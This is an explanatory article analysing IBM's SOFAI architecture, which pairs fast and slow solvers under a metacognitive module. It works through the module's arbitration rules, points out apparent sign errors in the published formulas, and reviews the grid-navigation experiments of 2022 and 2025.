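# SOFAI: IBM's fast-and-slow AI architecture and the module that decides when to deliberate

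## What SOFAI is and where it comes from

SOFAI, short for Slow and Fast AI, is a software architecture that IBM Research and a group of universities have been developing since 2020. It combines two kinds of problem-solving program. A fast solver (S1 in the papers) answers from past experience or training, without reasoning systematically about the particular problem. A slow solver (S2) reasons or searches over the problem and usually takes longer. A third component, the metacognitive module, evaluates the fast solver's answer and either accepts it or calls the slow solver. The system is meant to make better decisions in less time than either solver alone.

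*Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the system that finds its way across a grid. The program starts in one cell and has to reach a goal, without advance information about where the goal is or which cells and moves carry penalties. In each cell, the fast solver searches the record of earlier trips, picks the move with the best expected total reward (up and to the right, say), and attaches a confidence score, its estimate of how good that answer is. The module accepts the move if the confidence is high enough and the trip so far has gone about as well as trips to this cell usually do. If the confidence is low, the module estimates whether there is time to run the slow solver and whether the improvement would be worth that time. If so, the slow solver compares the available moves, up to eight of them, and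 its choice replaces the fast solver's. The procedure repeats in the next cell.

### What the design takes from psychology

The words "fast" and "slow" come from Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), which brought to a general audience the dual-process theory that people decide in two ways. System 1 is quick, intuitive and often unconscious. It relies on rules of thumb and is sometimes wrong. System 2 is the attentive, step-by-step thinking needed for a long calculation. Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) say in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* that System 1 makes about 95% of human decisions, but they cite no source for the figure.

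Tasks can also move from System 2 to System 1. People use System 2 when they learn to read, and later read their own language without effort. SOFAI's developers call this shift skill learning and want to reproduce it in software, with the fast solver gradually taking over problems that only the slow solver could handle at first. They do not expect every task to shift, and their standard example of one that always stays with System 2 is complex arithmetic.

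A system that can think fast or slow needs a way to recognize when a problem is too hard for a quick answer. People do this through metacognition, roughly the ability to think about one's own thinking. In SOFAI, the term means the processes a system uses to monitor and control its own cognitive activity, a definition that follows the psychologists Flavell and Nelson. Two findings about human thinking also shaped the module. People seem to make a rapid, unconscious assessment of an answer first and only sometimes follow it with deliberate introspection, so the module has a first check that takes little computation and a more careful second one. People also avoid effortful thinking unless they expect the result to be worth the effort, so the second check weighs the expected benefit of deliberating against the effort required.

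In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues (2025) write that they want to simulate how the fast and slow modes of decision making interact, not to mimic the brain's neurology or physiology. Booch and colleagues had already called the two systems "metaphors and short-hands for two broad classes of information processing".

That caution is wise, because psychologists do not agree that the two systems exist as units. Keren and Schul, whose objection appears in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), pointed out that speed, effort and consciousness do not always go together in experiments. A process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. If they are right, Kahneman's theory gives little reason to expect that a program with a fast half and a slow half will perform well, and no reason to expect that it will fail, so the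 case for the architecture has to come from experiments.

### The components

**Fast solvers.** In SOFAI, a solver is "fast" if it relies on experience. Examples include a language model and a program that looks up which move worked best last time. Such a solver needs training or accumulated records before it is useful, and its answering speed does not include the time this takes. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021), the first paper to use the name SOFAI, added the stricter assumption that a fast solver's running time does not grow with the size of the problem. The language models that later versions use as fast solvers do not fit this assumption well, since they take longer the more they have to read and write.

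**Slow solvers** use multi-step procedures such as search or logical inference, and tend to need more time as problems get bigger. Most early ones are symbolic programs, which work on explicit rules and descriptions. The 2025 definition also includes chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering, so the same model can fill either role. In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) used IBM's Granite 3.3 8B as a fast solver with its "thinking" mode off and, in other runs, as a slow solver with the mode on.

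**The metacognitive module.** Rossi (2024), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, a conference talk, described its role as "a centralized governance of the solvers". While the system is working on a problem, the module performs arbitration, the choice between accepting the fast answer and calling the slow solver. Between problems it has two other jobs. One is reflection: it re-solves past cases with the slow solver alone, compares the results with what actually happened, and adjusts later arbitration if the slow solver would have done better. The other is learning, which means updating the fast solvers and the system's stored records with each new decision. (In the papers of 2021 to 2023 a separate "model updater" kept the records. By 2025 the module had absorbed that work.)

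**The three models.** The architecture calls these records models, and the *model of self* matters most for arbitration. It holds past decisions, which solver made them, what time and memory they used, and how well they turned out. In the 2021 design it also covers the resources still available and those the module itself has consumed. The *model of the world* describes the tasks, the environment and the actions open to the solvers. The *model of others* holds knowledge and beliefs about other agents acting in the same environment. Not every system needs all three. The grid system in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) used the grid as its model of the world and a store of past trips as its model of self, and had no model of others.

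How often the module intervenes depends on what the solvers produce. In the grid, it judges every move. A planning program produces a complete sequence of actions, so the module judges only once per problem. The 2021 paper acknowledges that a module with one chance to intervene may have less influence on the outcome.

### Why the fast solver goes first, and why the module is separate

A new problem triggers the fast solver automatically, while a slow solver starts only if the module calls it. "The fast solver would always go first," Francesca Rossi, one of the project's leaders, said in an interview for Brodsky's *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, an article on IBM's website. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues gave two reasons for this in 2021. Starting with the fast solver saves time whenever its answer is good enough. It also gives the module a proposed answer and a confidence level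 to evaluate, so the module doesn't have to choose a solver based on the problem alone.

The module chooses between running the fast solver alone and running the fast solver followed by the slow one, so the system runs the fast solver even on problems it had no chance of solving. This overhead hardly matters when the slow solver needs a lot of computation. When the slow solver needs little, the overhead can outweigh the computation saved by skipping it, as happened with one of the two slow solvers that Yan, Fabiano and Abate (2026) tried in *Dual Process Motion Planning*.

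The second design choice is to have a central module, rather than the solvers, judge when to hand a problem over. Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues want engineers to be able to add or remove solvers over time. If each solver made this decision itself, each would need current information about which other solvers were available. With a central module, only that module needs this information.

They offer two further arguments, and both seem weaker. The first is that brain imaging shows metacognition to be distinct from processes such as memory and perception, which is odd support for a design that they say does not imitate the brain. The second is that language models are hard to govern and that people still make the intelligent choices from outside, such as how to prompt them. This is a reply to some researchers who think language models can review and correct their own answers, which would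 make a separate module unnecessary. The strength of the reply depends on how good language models are, and they have improved a great deal since the article appeared in August 2025. The argument about adding and removing solvers does not depend on how good the models are.

The separation is also incomplete, because the fast solver still supplies its own confidence, a simple form of metacognition. The module is only partly general. Khandelwal and colleagues note that in the language-model version, the parts that check an answer and generate feedback are specific to the problem domain. Checking a coloured graph, for example, takes different code from checking a repaired computer program. Developers can therefore add a new solver for an existing task fairly easily, but they have to rewrite some of the module for a new task.

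SOFAI does not assume that slow solvers are better or that fast solvers are always quicker. Its researchers repeatedly say that some tasks may suit fast solvers more, especially once the system has enough experience. They give the example of perception, which people handle with System 1 and would gain nothing by deliberating about. *Fast and Slow Planning* (Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues, 2023) notes that the slow solver may finish first on a very simple problem. In practice, some systems still favor the slow solver's answers. Once the module in the 2025 grid system has called the slow solver, it uses that solver's move without comparing it with the fast solver's proposal. Yan and colleagues assign their slow solvers the maximum confidence of 1 and describe this as following SOFAI's principle.

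SOFAI's developers also stress the clean division between components when they compare the system with older cognitive architectures, which are general computational models of the mind. In ACT-R, fast and slow behaviour both emerge from the interaction of shared memory and rule systems. CLARION separates implicit from explicit knowledge but, in their view, spreads the fast/slow split across interacting subsystems. SOFAI makes the split explicit and adds a module that adapts its choice of solver through reflection. Whether this sharper boundary is an advantage is debatable. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) argues instead that fast and slow processes are operating modes of a single architecture, and it recommends more for AI than adding a metacognition module. SOFAI's developers also distinguish it from algorithm portfolio selection, the established practice of choosing among several solvers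 for each problem, but that claim is hard to judge without the experiments.

### The project from 2020 to 2026

Booch and colleagues posted the founding paper in October 2020 and published it at the 2021 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It contains neither the name SOFAI nor a working system, though later papers credit it with introducing SOFAI. It sets out ten groups of research questions and, drawing on Marvin Minsky's "society of mind" and Rodney Brooks's work on robots, proposes an AI made of many simple components that run when a governing part needs them. The paper on metacognition introduced the name in October 2021 and announced two systems in progress. The one for the grid appeared in January 2022 and the one for planning in March 2023. In December 2024, Khandelwal, Pallagani and colleagues changed the design in *A Neurosymbolic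 Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring*. In their "SOFAI-v2", the module can give a failing fast solver feedback on its errors and run it again, several times if necessary, before calling the slow solver. The overview in *Communications of the ACM* and the language-model version, SOFAI-LM, both appeared in August 2025, and the fuller account of the grid system followed in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in October. Rossi, an IBM Fellow who also leads the company's work on AI ethics, is an author of all these papers. Her co-authors have come from IBM and from universities including South Carolina, Tulane, Brescia and Oxford. In January 2026 she, Keerthiram Murugesan and Erik Miehling presented IBM Research's *SOFAI-LM* as a teaching lab at the AAAI conference. The newest work, from September 2026, is Yan and colleagues' system for robot motion planning. It comes from Oxford and the Chinese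 University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and Francesco Fabiano is the only one of its three authors who worked on the earlier papers.

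## How the metacognitive module chooses a solver

SOFAI's rule for choosing a solver has kept the same basic structure since 2021, but its tests and formulas vary between systems. The 2025 grid system has the most detailed version, which its developers published as fifteen lines of pseudocode (a program outline for human readers) with a commentary.

### The two phases

The 2021 paper on metacognition outlines a quick check in which the module accepts the fast answer if too little time or memory remains to finish its own assessment. Otherwise, the module accepts the answer if confidence in it is high enough relative to the expected reward for solving the task. The designers expected the module to accept many answers at this stage.

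If the fast solver's answer fails the quick check, the module looks up in the model of self how well the slow solver has done on this task and what resources it used. It also estimates the reward of the fast answer from past results and multiplies that estimate by the fast solver's confidence. It calls the slow solver only if the expected extra reward outweighs the expected resource use.

This version assumes one solver of each kind and plenty of past experience with exactly the same problem. The second assumption is reasonable in a small grid, where the same cell comes up hundreds of times, but much less so for problems that rarely repeat. The designers left open how the module should recognize that two problems are similar enough to share a record.

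By 2025 the cost-benefit comparison had become optional. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, the module skips it for tasks that need a fully correct answer, such as planning problems. For these tasks, it calls the slow solver immediately if the fast answer fails the quick check and there is time. The module still makes the comparison for tasks that tolerate imperfect answers, such as grid navigation, where a trip that breaks a rule incurs a penalty but can still reach the goal.

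### The 2025 rule, line by line

The rule that Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues call Algorithm 1 takes as input the move that the fast solver proposes, that solver's confidence in it, the current cell, and the trip so far. It also uses a risk-aversion value, ra, from 0 to 1, that expresses how serious a bad decision would be. Whoever runs the system must supply this value.

Line 1 computes the module's trust in the fast solver:

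trust = min(confidence, share of the fast solver's past moves that broke no rule)

Trust is the lower of the fast solver's confidence and its record, so a high value for one cannot make up for a low value for the other. The record is a share calculated over all the solver's moves, not just those in the current cell. A solver that does well everywhere except in one corner of the grid therefore still has a high share when it enters that corner, and only low confidence can reduce the module's trust in it there.

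In the quick check on line 2, the module considers the slow solver if the trip's reward so far is below 0.95 times the average for trips that reached this cell, or if trust is no higher than ra. Otherwise it accepts the fast solver's move at once. The factor of 0.95 allows a trip to be slightly worse than average without triggering the more demanding assessment.

The test of the trip's reward is based on moves already made. An early penalty can keep a trip below average for many moves, although the slow solver can't recover those points. The test makes sense if a bad trip is a sign that the fast solver is choosing badly, but that sign isn't very reliable in this grid, where a move has a 10% chance of landing in the wrong cell.

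Lines 3 to 6 check the time:

expected cost = slow solver's expected time ÷ time remaining

If the result is above 1, the slow solver probably cannot finish, and the module returns the fast move. This check does not use the risk aversion value, ra, so when time is short the module returns the fast answer even if the fast solver has near-zero confidence and a long record of broken rules. The algorithm has no option to stop or ask a person.

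Lines 7 to 10 add random exploration. With probability ε × (1 − ra), the module skips the comparison and picks one of the two solvers at random. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues describe this probability as very small but do not give a value for ε. Exploration is useful because the module evaluates the slow solver by its past results. If the module seldom tried that solver in some cell, an unlucky early result could permanently stop it from choosing the solver there.

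Line 11 makes the main decision (the commentary calls it line 10). The module calls the slow solver if

expected reward with the slow solver − expected reward of the fast move ≥ expected cost − reflection

The reflection term accounts for what was learned on past trips. Both expected rewards depend on ra, since a higher value gives more weight to the penalties for broken rules, but the paper gives no formula for this. The calculation leaves out the resources the fast solver used, because that solver has already run.

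As printed, the two sides of line 11 are on very different scales. Breaking one rule in the grid loses 50 points, while the expected cost cannot exceed 1 by the time the module reaches this line, so almost any gain measured in points would outweigh it. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* says that the module normalizes the gain to make it comparable with the cost, but not how. The omission is significant because the normalization determines how many points of reward a given share of the remaining time is worth.

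The two extreme settings of ra affect the lines as follows.

| Lines | ra = 0 | ra = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: trust | No effect | No effect |
| 2: quick check | Low trust matters only if it is exactly 0, so in practice only a poor trip so far leads further | Trust cannot be higher than 1, so every move goes on to the time check |
| 3–6: time check | No effect | No effect |
| 7–10: exploration | Random choice of solver with probability ε | No random choice |
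| 11: comparison | Penalties count least | Penalties count most; expected cost and reflection stay the same |

At maximum risk aversion (ra = 1), the module considers the slow solver at every move but can still decide not to use it. In the grid experiment, the slow solver chose about 34% of the moves at ra = 1 and 22% at ra = 0.

Trust appears only in line 2, and at ra = 1 every move passes through line 2 regardless of trust. The fast solver's confidence therefore has no influence on the decision at the setting where a user cares most about getting it right. Under the 2021 outline, confidence would still have had some influence, because the module also multiplied the fast answer's expected reward by the confidence.

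### A worked example

Suppose the fast solver proposes a move with a confidence of 0.7, and 90% of its past moves broke no rule. The trip has gone better than usual. Risk aversion is 0.8, the slow solver needs 20 milliseconds on average, and 200 milliseconds remain. The normalized gain from calling the slow solver is 0.25, and the reflection term is 0.

Trust is 0.7, the lower of 0.7 and 0.9. Since this is below the risk aversion of 0.8, the module considers the slow solver. The expected cost is 20 ÷ 200 = 0.1, so there is enough time. A random choice is unlikely. If ε were 0.05, its probability would be 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. The module goes on to line 11, where the gain of 0.25 is greater than the cost of 0.1, so it calls the slow solver.

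If the move is just as risky but the remaining time falls from 200 milliseconds to 50, the expected cost rises to 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4. This is more than 0.25, so the module uses the fast move. With 15 milliseconds left, the cost would be 1.33 and the module would not reach the comparison.

A different confidence value can also change the decision. If confidence were 0.85 instead of 0.7, trust would be 0.85, which is above the risk aversion, so the module would accept the move at line 2 without estimating any gain.

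The time rule also favors using the slow solver early in a trip. Suppose every move offers the same gain of 0.25 and fails the quick check, and ignore exploration and the fast solver's own running time. Starting with 200 milliseconds, the module calls the slow solver seven times, which leaves 60. An eighth call would have an expected cost of 20 ÷ 60 = 0.33, so the module stops calling it, although there is time for three more calls. The module can still call the slow solver for a later move that offers a larger gain, but the rule doesn't reserve time for a difficult part of the grid.

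### Reflection and learning

In the grid, reflection covers a share of the most recent trips. According to *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, if a trip includes moves by the fast solver, the module keeps the moves before the fast solver's first one and has the slow solver make every move from there. In the reported runs, the module did this after every 25 trips, using the latest 20% of trips in its record.

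Algorithm 2 turns the results into one number. It scores each trip by multiplying its reward by its length, so a trip with a reward of −100 over 10 moves scores −1,000. Higher scores, those closer to zero, are better. The module adds up the differences in score between the actual trips and the reconstructed ones, then divides by the sum of the absolute differences, which gives a value between −1 and 1. A positive value is meant to show that the slow solver did better. Line 11 subtracts the value from the cost, so a positive value makes a call to the slow solver more likely.

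The calculation largely discards the size of the improvement. If the slow solver does better on every trip, reflection is at its maximum of 1, whether the margin is one point or a thousand. Size affects the result only when the slow solver does better on some trips and worse on others. If it is 300 points better on one trip and 100 worse on another, reflection is (300 − 100) ÷ (300 + 100) = 0.5.

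A value of that size has a large effect on line 11. With an expected cost of 0.1 and a reflection of 0.5, the required gain is −0.4, so the module calls the slow solver even when it expects somewhat worse results from it. When reflection is at its maximum of 1, the required gain is never above zero. Letting reflection override the other estimates to some extent may be reasonable, since a short record may understate what the slow solver can do. But the same reflection value applies in every cell, including those where the fast solver has a long and good record.

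The two 2025 accounts give different ranges for the result. Algorithm 2 can return a negative value, which would make the slow solver less likely to run. The other account scales the result to between 0 and 1, so it can only make deliberation more likely. That account also states that reflection can reduce the slow solver's use, but on this scale that would require the value to fall from an earlier, higher one.

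Reflection also takes computing time. If the 20% refers to the whole record, which is how Algorithm 2 reads, the module reconstructs up to 5 trips after the first 25 and up to 100 after the first 500. Over 500 trips, that could total 1,050 reconstructions, more than twice the number of real trips. This doesn't slow individual moves, but it matters if the aim is to reduce total computation. The module also needs a way to determine where moves that weren't made would have led. A simulated grid provides one, while a robot in a real building would need a good model of the building.

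After each trip that reaches the goal, the module stores each move with its starting and ending cells, any penalty, the time taken to choose it, and the solver that chose it. The fast solver can then use the slow solver's good moves as experience, without separate training. The same entries update the averages and expected times in Algorithm 1, but the slow solver does not change.

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues, in contrast, describe the module as storing every new decision, without requiring that the trip reach the goal. Leaving failed trips out of the record would make both solvers look better than they are, and the fast solver could not learn from the moves that led to failure.

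### How the 2022 rule differed

The first grid system had no parameter called risk aversion. Ganapini and colleagues used a set of fixed thresholds instead, numbered t1 to t6, although no t5 appears in the rule. They tried many combinations of values and reported results for this one:

| Threshold | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | 200 | Consider the slow solver if the system has made 200 or fewer decisions in this cell |
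| t2 | 0.8 | Consider it if the trip's reward so far, divided by the average at this cell, is 0.8 or less |
| t3 | 0.4 | Consider it if the fast solver's confidence is 0.4 or less |
| t6 | 1 | Choose a solver at random if the slow solver has made no more than one decision in this cell |
| t4 | 0 | Call the slow solver if the expected gain divided by the expected cost is greater than 0, and there is time |

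In the 2022 rule, the thresholds t1 and t6 made the module always consider the slow solver during the first 200 decisions in a cell, when it had little experience there. The 2025 rule has no such test and relies on low confidence or a poor trip to detect unfamiliar cells. At ra = 0, it could accept the fast solver's move in a cell where that solver has no experience and picks at random. The 2025 rule does check the remaining time before it explores, whereas the 2022 rule made its random choice first and could start the slow solver with too little time left to finish.

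With t4 set to 0, as in the reported configuration, the module called the slow solver whenever the expected improvement was positive and there was time. It did not weigh the gain against the cost, because a gain divided by a positive cost is greater than 0 whenever the gain is, however high the cost. The paper does not discuss this consequence. The subtraction in the 2025 rule fixed the problem, since the gain now has to reach a level that rises with the cost.

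The commentary on the 2022 rule also contradicts the pseudocode. In the pseudocode, the module considers the slow solver if there is any one warning sign (little experience, a low reward ratio or low confidence), but according to the commentary, it accepts the fast answer if any one of these measures is reassuring. In a cell with 300 past decisions and a confidence of 0.3, the module would assess further under the pseudocode but accept the fast answer immediately under the commentary. The pseudocode is more cautious and fits the general outline better. Ganapini and colleagues reprinted both unchanged in the version they presented at a symposium in November 2022.

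The 2022 paper also gives the only printed formula for the grid solver's confidence (Algorithm 1 of 2025 just takes the number as an input):

confidence = sigmoid((r − 0.5) ÷ (σ + 10⁻¹⁰))

r is the probability that the system takes this move in this cell, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards that followed, a measure of how much they varied. The sigmoid function converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and converts 0 into 0.5. The small constant prevents division by zero.

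This measure of confidence is strange because it depends on how often the system makes a move and how consistent the results are, but not on whether they are good. If the system makes a move 90% of the time and the move always incurs the same heavy penalty, its confidence in that move is close to 1.

For less common moves, more variation unexpectedly raises the confidence. If the system makes a move 30% of the time and σ is 0.1, the confidence is about 0.12, which fails the threshold of 0.4. If σ is 20, the confidence rises to about 0.50 and the move passes. A move can fail only if σ is below about 1.2 points, in a grid where breaking one rule loses 50 points. Unless the program rescales the rewards first, the confidence test would hardly ever reject a move with unpredictable consequences.

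### What negative rewards do to the formulas

In the grid, each move subtracts 4 points, each broken rule subtracts 50, and only reaching the goal adds points (10). A trip's running total is therefore negative from the first move until at least the last. Several of the formulas would work as described if rewards were positive, but not when they are negative.

The 0.95 in line 2 of the 2025 rule was meant to make the test more lenient, but it makes the test stricter. If the average total at a cell is −100, the threshold is −95. A trip with a total of −98 is slightly better than average but still below the threshold, so the module considers the slow solver. Multiplying by 1.05 would have given the intended tolerance.

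The 2022 ratio test has a worse problem, because negative rewards reverse it. With the same average of −100, a trip with a reward of −60 is going better than average, but its ratio is 0.6. That is below the threshold of 0.8, so the module considers the slow solver. A trip with a reward of −200 has a ratio of 2, which counts as satisfactory even though the trip is going worse than average.

Multiplying expected reward by confidence causes a similar problem. The 2021 paper calls this approach risk-averse, which is true for positive rewards, because low confidence lowers a move's score, but low confidence raises the score when rewards are negative. The 2022 fast solver picks the move with the highest product. Given one move with an expected reward of −10 and a confidence of 0.9, and another with an expected reward of −40 and a confidence of 0.1, it would compare −9 with −4 and choose the second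 move, even though its expected penalty is four times as large.

Algorithm 2 seems to subtract in the wrong order. It subtracts the score of the slow solver's version of the trip from the score of the actual trip. If the actual trip scored −1,000 and the slow solver's version −480, the difference is −520 and reflection is set to −1. Line 11 then adds 1 to the required gain. This makes the module less likely to call the slow solver just after that solver has done better, which is the opposite of the effect the commentary describes.

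Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues have made their code public, and the program that produced the results may calculate these quantities differently from the printed formulas. Their figures suggest that it does. They ran the 2025 system with and without reflection in 30 combinations of settings. The slow solver on its own earned better average rewards than the combined system in nearly all of them, so the printed subtraction should usually have reduced its use. Reflection instead increased the slow solver's share of moves in 29 combinations and left it the same, to the nearest percentage point, in the other, so the program probably follows the commentary.

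The results for the tolerance don't match the printed formula either. The researchers tried factors of 0.5, 0.95 and 1 in line 2. With negative rewards, a lower factor should lead the module to consider the slow solver more often, but in the runs it led to less use of that solver. In one set, with a fast solver that moved at random, the slow solver's share was 38% at a factor of 1 and 7% at 0.5. A test with the signs corrected would produce this pattern, but so would the reversed ratio test from 2022, which also becomes harder to trigger as its threshold falls. The program therefore probably did not use line 2 as printed, but the results don't show whether it called for deliberation on trips that were going badly or on trips that were going well.

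## Experiment one: moving through a grid with penalties

The grid was the first working version of SOFAI. The developers published one set of results in 2022 and a larger one in 2025.

### The task

In 2022, Ganapini and colleagues used a grid with 9 rows and 9 columns. The agent lost 4 points for each move and 50 for each constraint violation, and gained 10 for reaching the goal. Each grid had 2 directions of movement that were penalized anywhere in the grid, 6 individually penalized cells, and another 12 cells that were penalized for being green or blue. In 2025, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues kept the total of 18 penalized cells but raised the penalized directions to 4 in their main runs.

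The system has a 10% chance of moving into a neighboring cell it did not choose, so even a careful route sometimes leads to a penalty.

The penalty values come from an earlier paper by an overlapping team. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) studied how a program could infer unstated rules from the trips of another program that follows them. In its random grids, the start and the goal were at least eight moves apart. The 2025 grids only required a distance of two cells, so some trips may have been very short.

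Each grid has one start and one goal, and the system travels between them 1,000 times in the 2022 experiment and 500 times in the 2025 one. "Experience" therefore means repeated trips between the same two points. Neither experiment tested whether what the fast solver had learned helped with a different goal or in a different grid.

### The fast solver

The fast solver normally picks the move with the best expected reward on record. For the 2025 experiment, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues built five versions that differ in pRand, the probability that the solver ignores its records and moves at random. The module therefore had fast solvers of very different quality to work with.

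On its own, the fast solver did better with some randomness, losing an average of 453 points per trip at pRand = 0.25, compared with 622 at pRand = 0. A solver that always takes the best-known move can go round in circles without discovering anything better.

### How the slow solver deliberates

The slow solver uses multi-alternative decision field theory (MDFT), a psychological model of how people choose between several options. In this model, a person's attention shifts between the options' features, and their preferences build up until they choose one. Ganapini and colleagues explain it with the example of a student choosing lunch in a cafeteria.

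The student first rates each dish for taste and health. These ratings form the matrix M:

| | Taste | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 1 | 5 |
| Burrito | 5 | 1 |
| Vegetable pasta | 2 | 3 |

At each step the student thinks about only one of the two attributes. The attention weights are the probabilities of thinking about each one, here 0.55 for taste and 0.45 for health.

The contrast matrix C then compares each dish with the average of the other two on that attribute. The result is the dish's valence, its advantage or disadvantage at that moment. When the student thinks about taste, the salad's valence is 1 − (5 + 2) ÷ 2 = −2.5, the burrito's is 3.5 and the pasta's is −1. When the student thinks about health, the valences are 3, −3 and 0.

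The model adds these valences to the preferences from earlier steps:

P(t + 1) = S × P(t) + V(t + 1)

P holds the preferences, which start at zero, and V holds the valences. The feedback matrix S determines how much of the old preferences carries over. In the example, the preference for each dish keeps 90% of its previous value, and a strong preference for one dish slightly lowers the preference for similar dishes. The factor for this effect is −0.0405 for the salad and the pasta, the most similar pair, −0.0047 for the burrito and the pasta, and zero for the salad and the burrito.

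Deliberation can stop after a fixed number of steps or when a preference reaches a threshold. SOFAI's slow solver uses a threshold. Suppose it is 5 and the student happens to think about taste, health, taste and taste again:

| Step | Attention | Salad | Burrito | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taste | −2.50 | 3.50 | −1.00 |
| 2 | Health | 0.79 | 0.15 | −0.82 |
| 3 | Taste | −1.76 | 3.64 | −1.77 |
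| 4 | Taste | −4.01 | 6.79 | −2.54 |

The burrito wins at the fourth step. If the student had thought about health in the first two steps, the salad would have reached 5.7 and won, so the same ratings can lead to different choices.

MDFT can also reproduce some human habits that simpler formulas cannot, such as the compromise effect, in which people favor an option that is fairly good on both attributes over options that are excellent on one and poor on the other. Glazier and colleagues give an example with three moves that score 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 on one attribute and 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 on the other. Whatever the weights, a weighted average gives the middle move 1/3 and at least one of the other moves the same or more. MDFT can make the middle move the most likely choice. In their tests on 100 random grids, MDFT also produced shorter trips with fewer violations than a weighted average did.

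In SOFAI's grid, the options are the available moves, and the two attributes are estimates of how good each move is in the real grid and in an imaginary copy without constraints, where the quickest route is always best. Both estimates are Q-values, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error). A Q-value is the total reward expected from making a given move in a given cell.

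The 2025 system sets the attention weights by comparing the length of the trip so far with the usual length of trips to that cell. The more the trip exceeds the usual length, the more attention goes to speed and the less to the constraints. Risk aversion can make the module call the slow solver more often, but it doesn't affect these weights, so it doesn't make the solver's own decisions more cautious.

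Two features of this slow solver affect every comparison below. The first is that it starts with knowledge of the grid. Its Q-values come from earlier training on the same grid, so they reflect the constraints and the position of the goal. The developers do not report how long that training took. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues write that SOFAI's agents know neither the constraints nor the goal's position, but this is true only of the fast solver at the start. The fast solver has to learn everything for itself, which makes its poor results when working alone less surprising.

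MDFT is also not designed to maximize reward. A well-trained program that always took the move with the highest Q-value in the constrained grid would do so. MDFT sometimes earns less reward because it follows a more human pattern of choice, so a system can earn more than this slow solver without being especially good at the task.

### The 2022 results

Ganapini and colleagues randomly generated 10 grids and had each system make 1,000 trips through each grid. They tried three versions of SOFAI with different rules for the slow solver's attention, and focused on one that attends to the constraints only after many violations in a trip. That version did as well as or better than the other two.

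The fast solver alone performed very badly on trip length, reward and time. SOFAI did better than either solver alone on average reward and time. Its advantage over the slow solver was mainly in time, since the two had comparable reward and length trip by trip. SOFAI eventually became faster than even the fast solver alone. Without the slow solver's good moves to learn from, the fast solver kept making long trips, and its many quick decisions took more time in total than a few slow ones.

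The researchers also tested two ordinary reinforcement learning programs, one trained to avoid penalties and one trained only to reach the goal. They describe the results of all the systems except the fast solver as comparable. The slow solver takes its ratings from the Q-values of two such programs, so if following the Q-values alone works about as well, the deliberation and the metacognitive module add little on this task. The 2025 results don't include a reinforcement learning baseline.

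At first the slow solver made most of SOFAI's moves. After about 450 trips, the fast solver was making more of them, and its moves had improved, although they still earned less on average than the slow solver's. Ganapini and colleagues compare this with a person who deliberates over an unfamiliar problem until it becomes familiar. The comparison is reasonable, but the 2022 rule's threshold of 200 decisions per cell caused some of the delay.

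They also claim that SOFAI's trips are "human-like". To test this, they compared the trips with those of MDFT, SOFAI's own slow solver, rather than with human trips across such a grid. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of trips have the same distribution and grows as the distributions differ. SOFAI's trips were much closer to MDFT's than the fast solver's were.

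SOFAI was bound to do well on this measure because MDFT chose many of SOFAI's moves directly, and the fast solver learned from those moves. The fast solver alone had neither advantage. The result shows that SOFAI behaves like MDFT, which is one of its parts. Whether SOFAI behaves like a person depends on how well MDFT predicts people in this task, which Glazier and colleagues did not test. They compared MDFT's trips with those of a program that followed the best possible policy, and wrote that they planned experiments with human decision makers.

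### The 2025 results

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues again used 10 random grids, this time with 500 trips in each. The slow solver alone averaged a reward of −208, a length of 11.5 moves and a time of 236 milliseconds per trip. The other averages depend on the version of the fast solver:

| pRand | Fast solver alone: reward | Moves | Time (ms) | SOFAI: reward | Moves | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
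| 1 | −3,245 | 73.9 | 0.3 | −213 | 12.1 | 207 |
| 0.75 | −1,280 | 31.2 | 1.5 | −179 | 10.9 | 148 |
| 0.5 | −721 | 18.7 | 1.6 | −146 | 10.1 | 110 |
| 0.25 | −453 | 12.2 | 1.3 | −121 | 9.4 | 70 |
| 0 | −622 | 21.6 | 26.3 | −156 | 16.3 | 100 |

SOFAI does best at pRand = 0.25, where it earns more and makes shorter trips than either solver alone, in 71% less time than the slow solver. With a completely random fast solver, it earns nearly as much as the slow solver and takes 12% less time. These results support the developers' claim that the module can compensate for a poor fast solver.

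The fast solver takes about twenty times as long at pRand = 0 as at pRand = 0.25. The developers attribute this to longer trips and to having to calculate expected rewards at every step. But the trips are only 1.8 times as long, and at pRand = 0.25 the solver already makes the calculation at three-quarters of the steps, so these account for a factor of about 2.4. The rest may come from searching a record that grows when the solver goes round in circles.

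At pRand = 0, SOFAI's trips are 42% longer than the slow solver's. Over all five versions, they average 11.8 moves, compared with 11.5 for the slow solver. The developers therefore overstate the result slightly when they write that SOFAI is on average better than the slow solver "on all counts".

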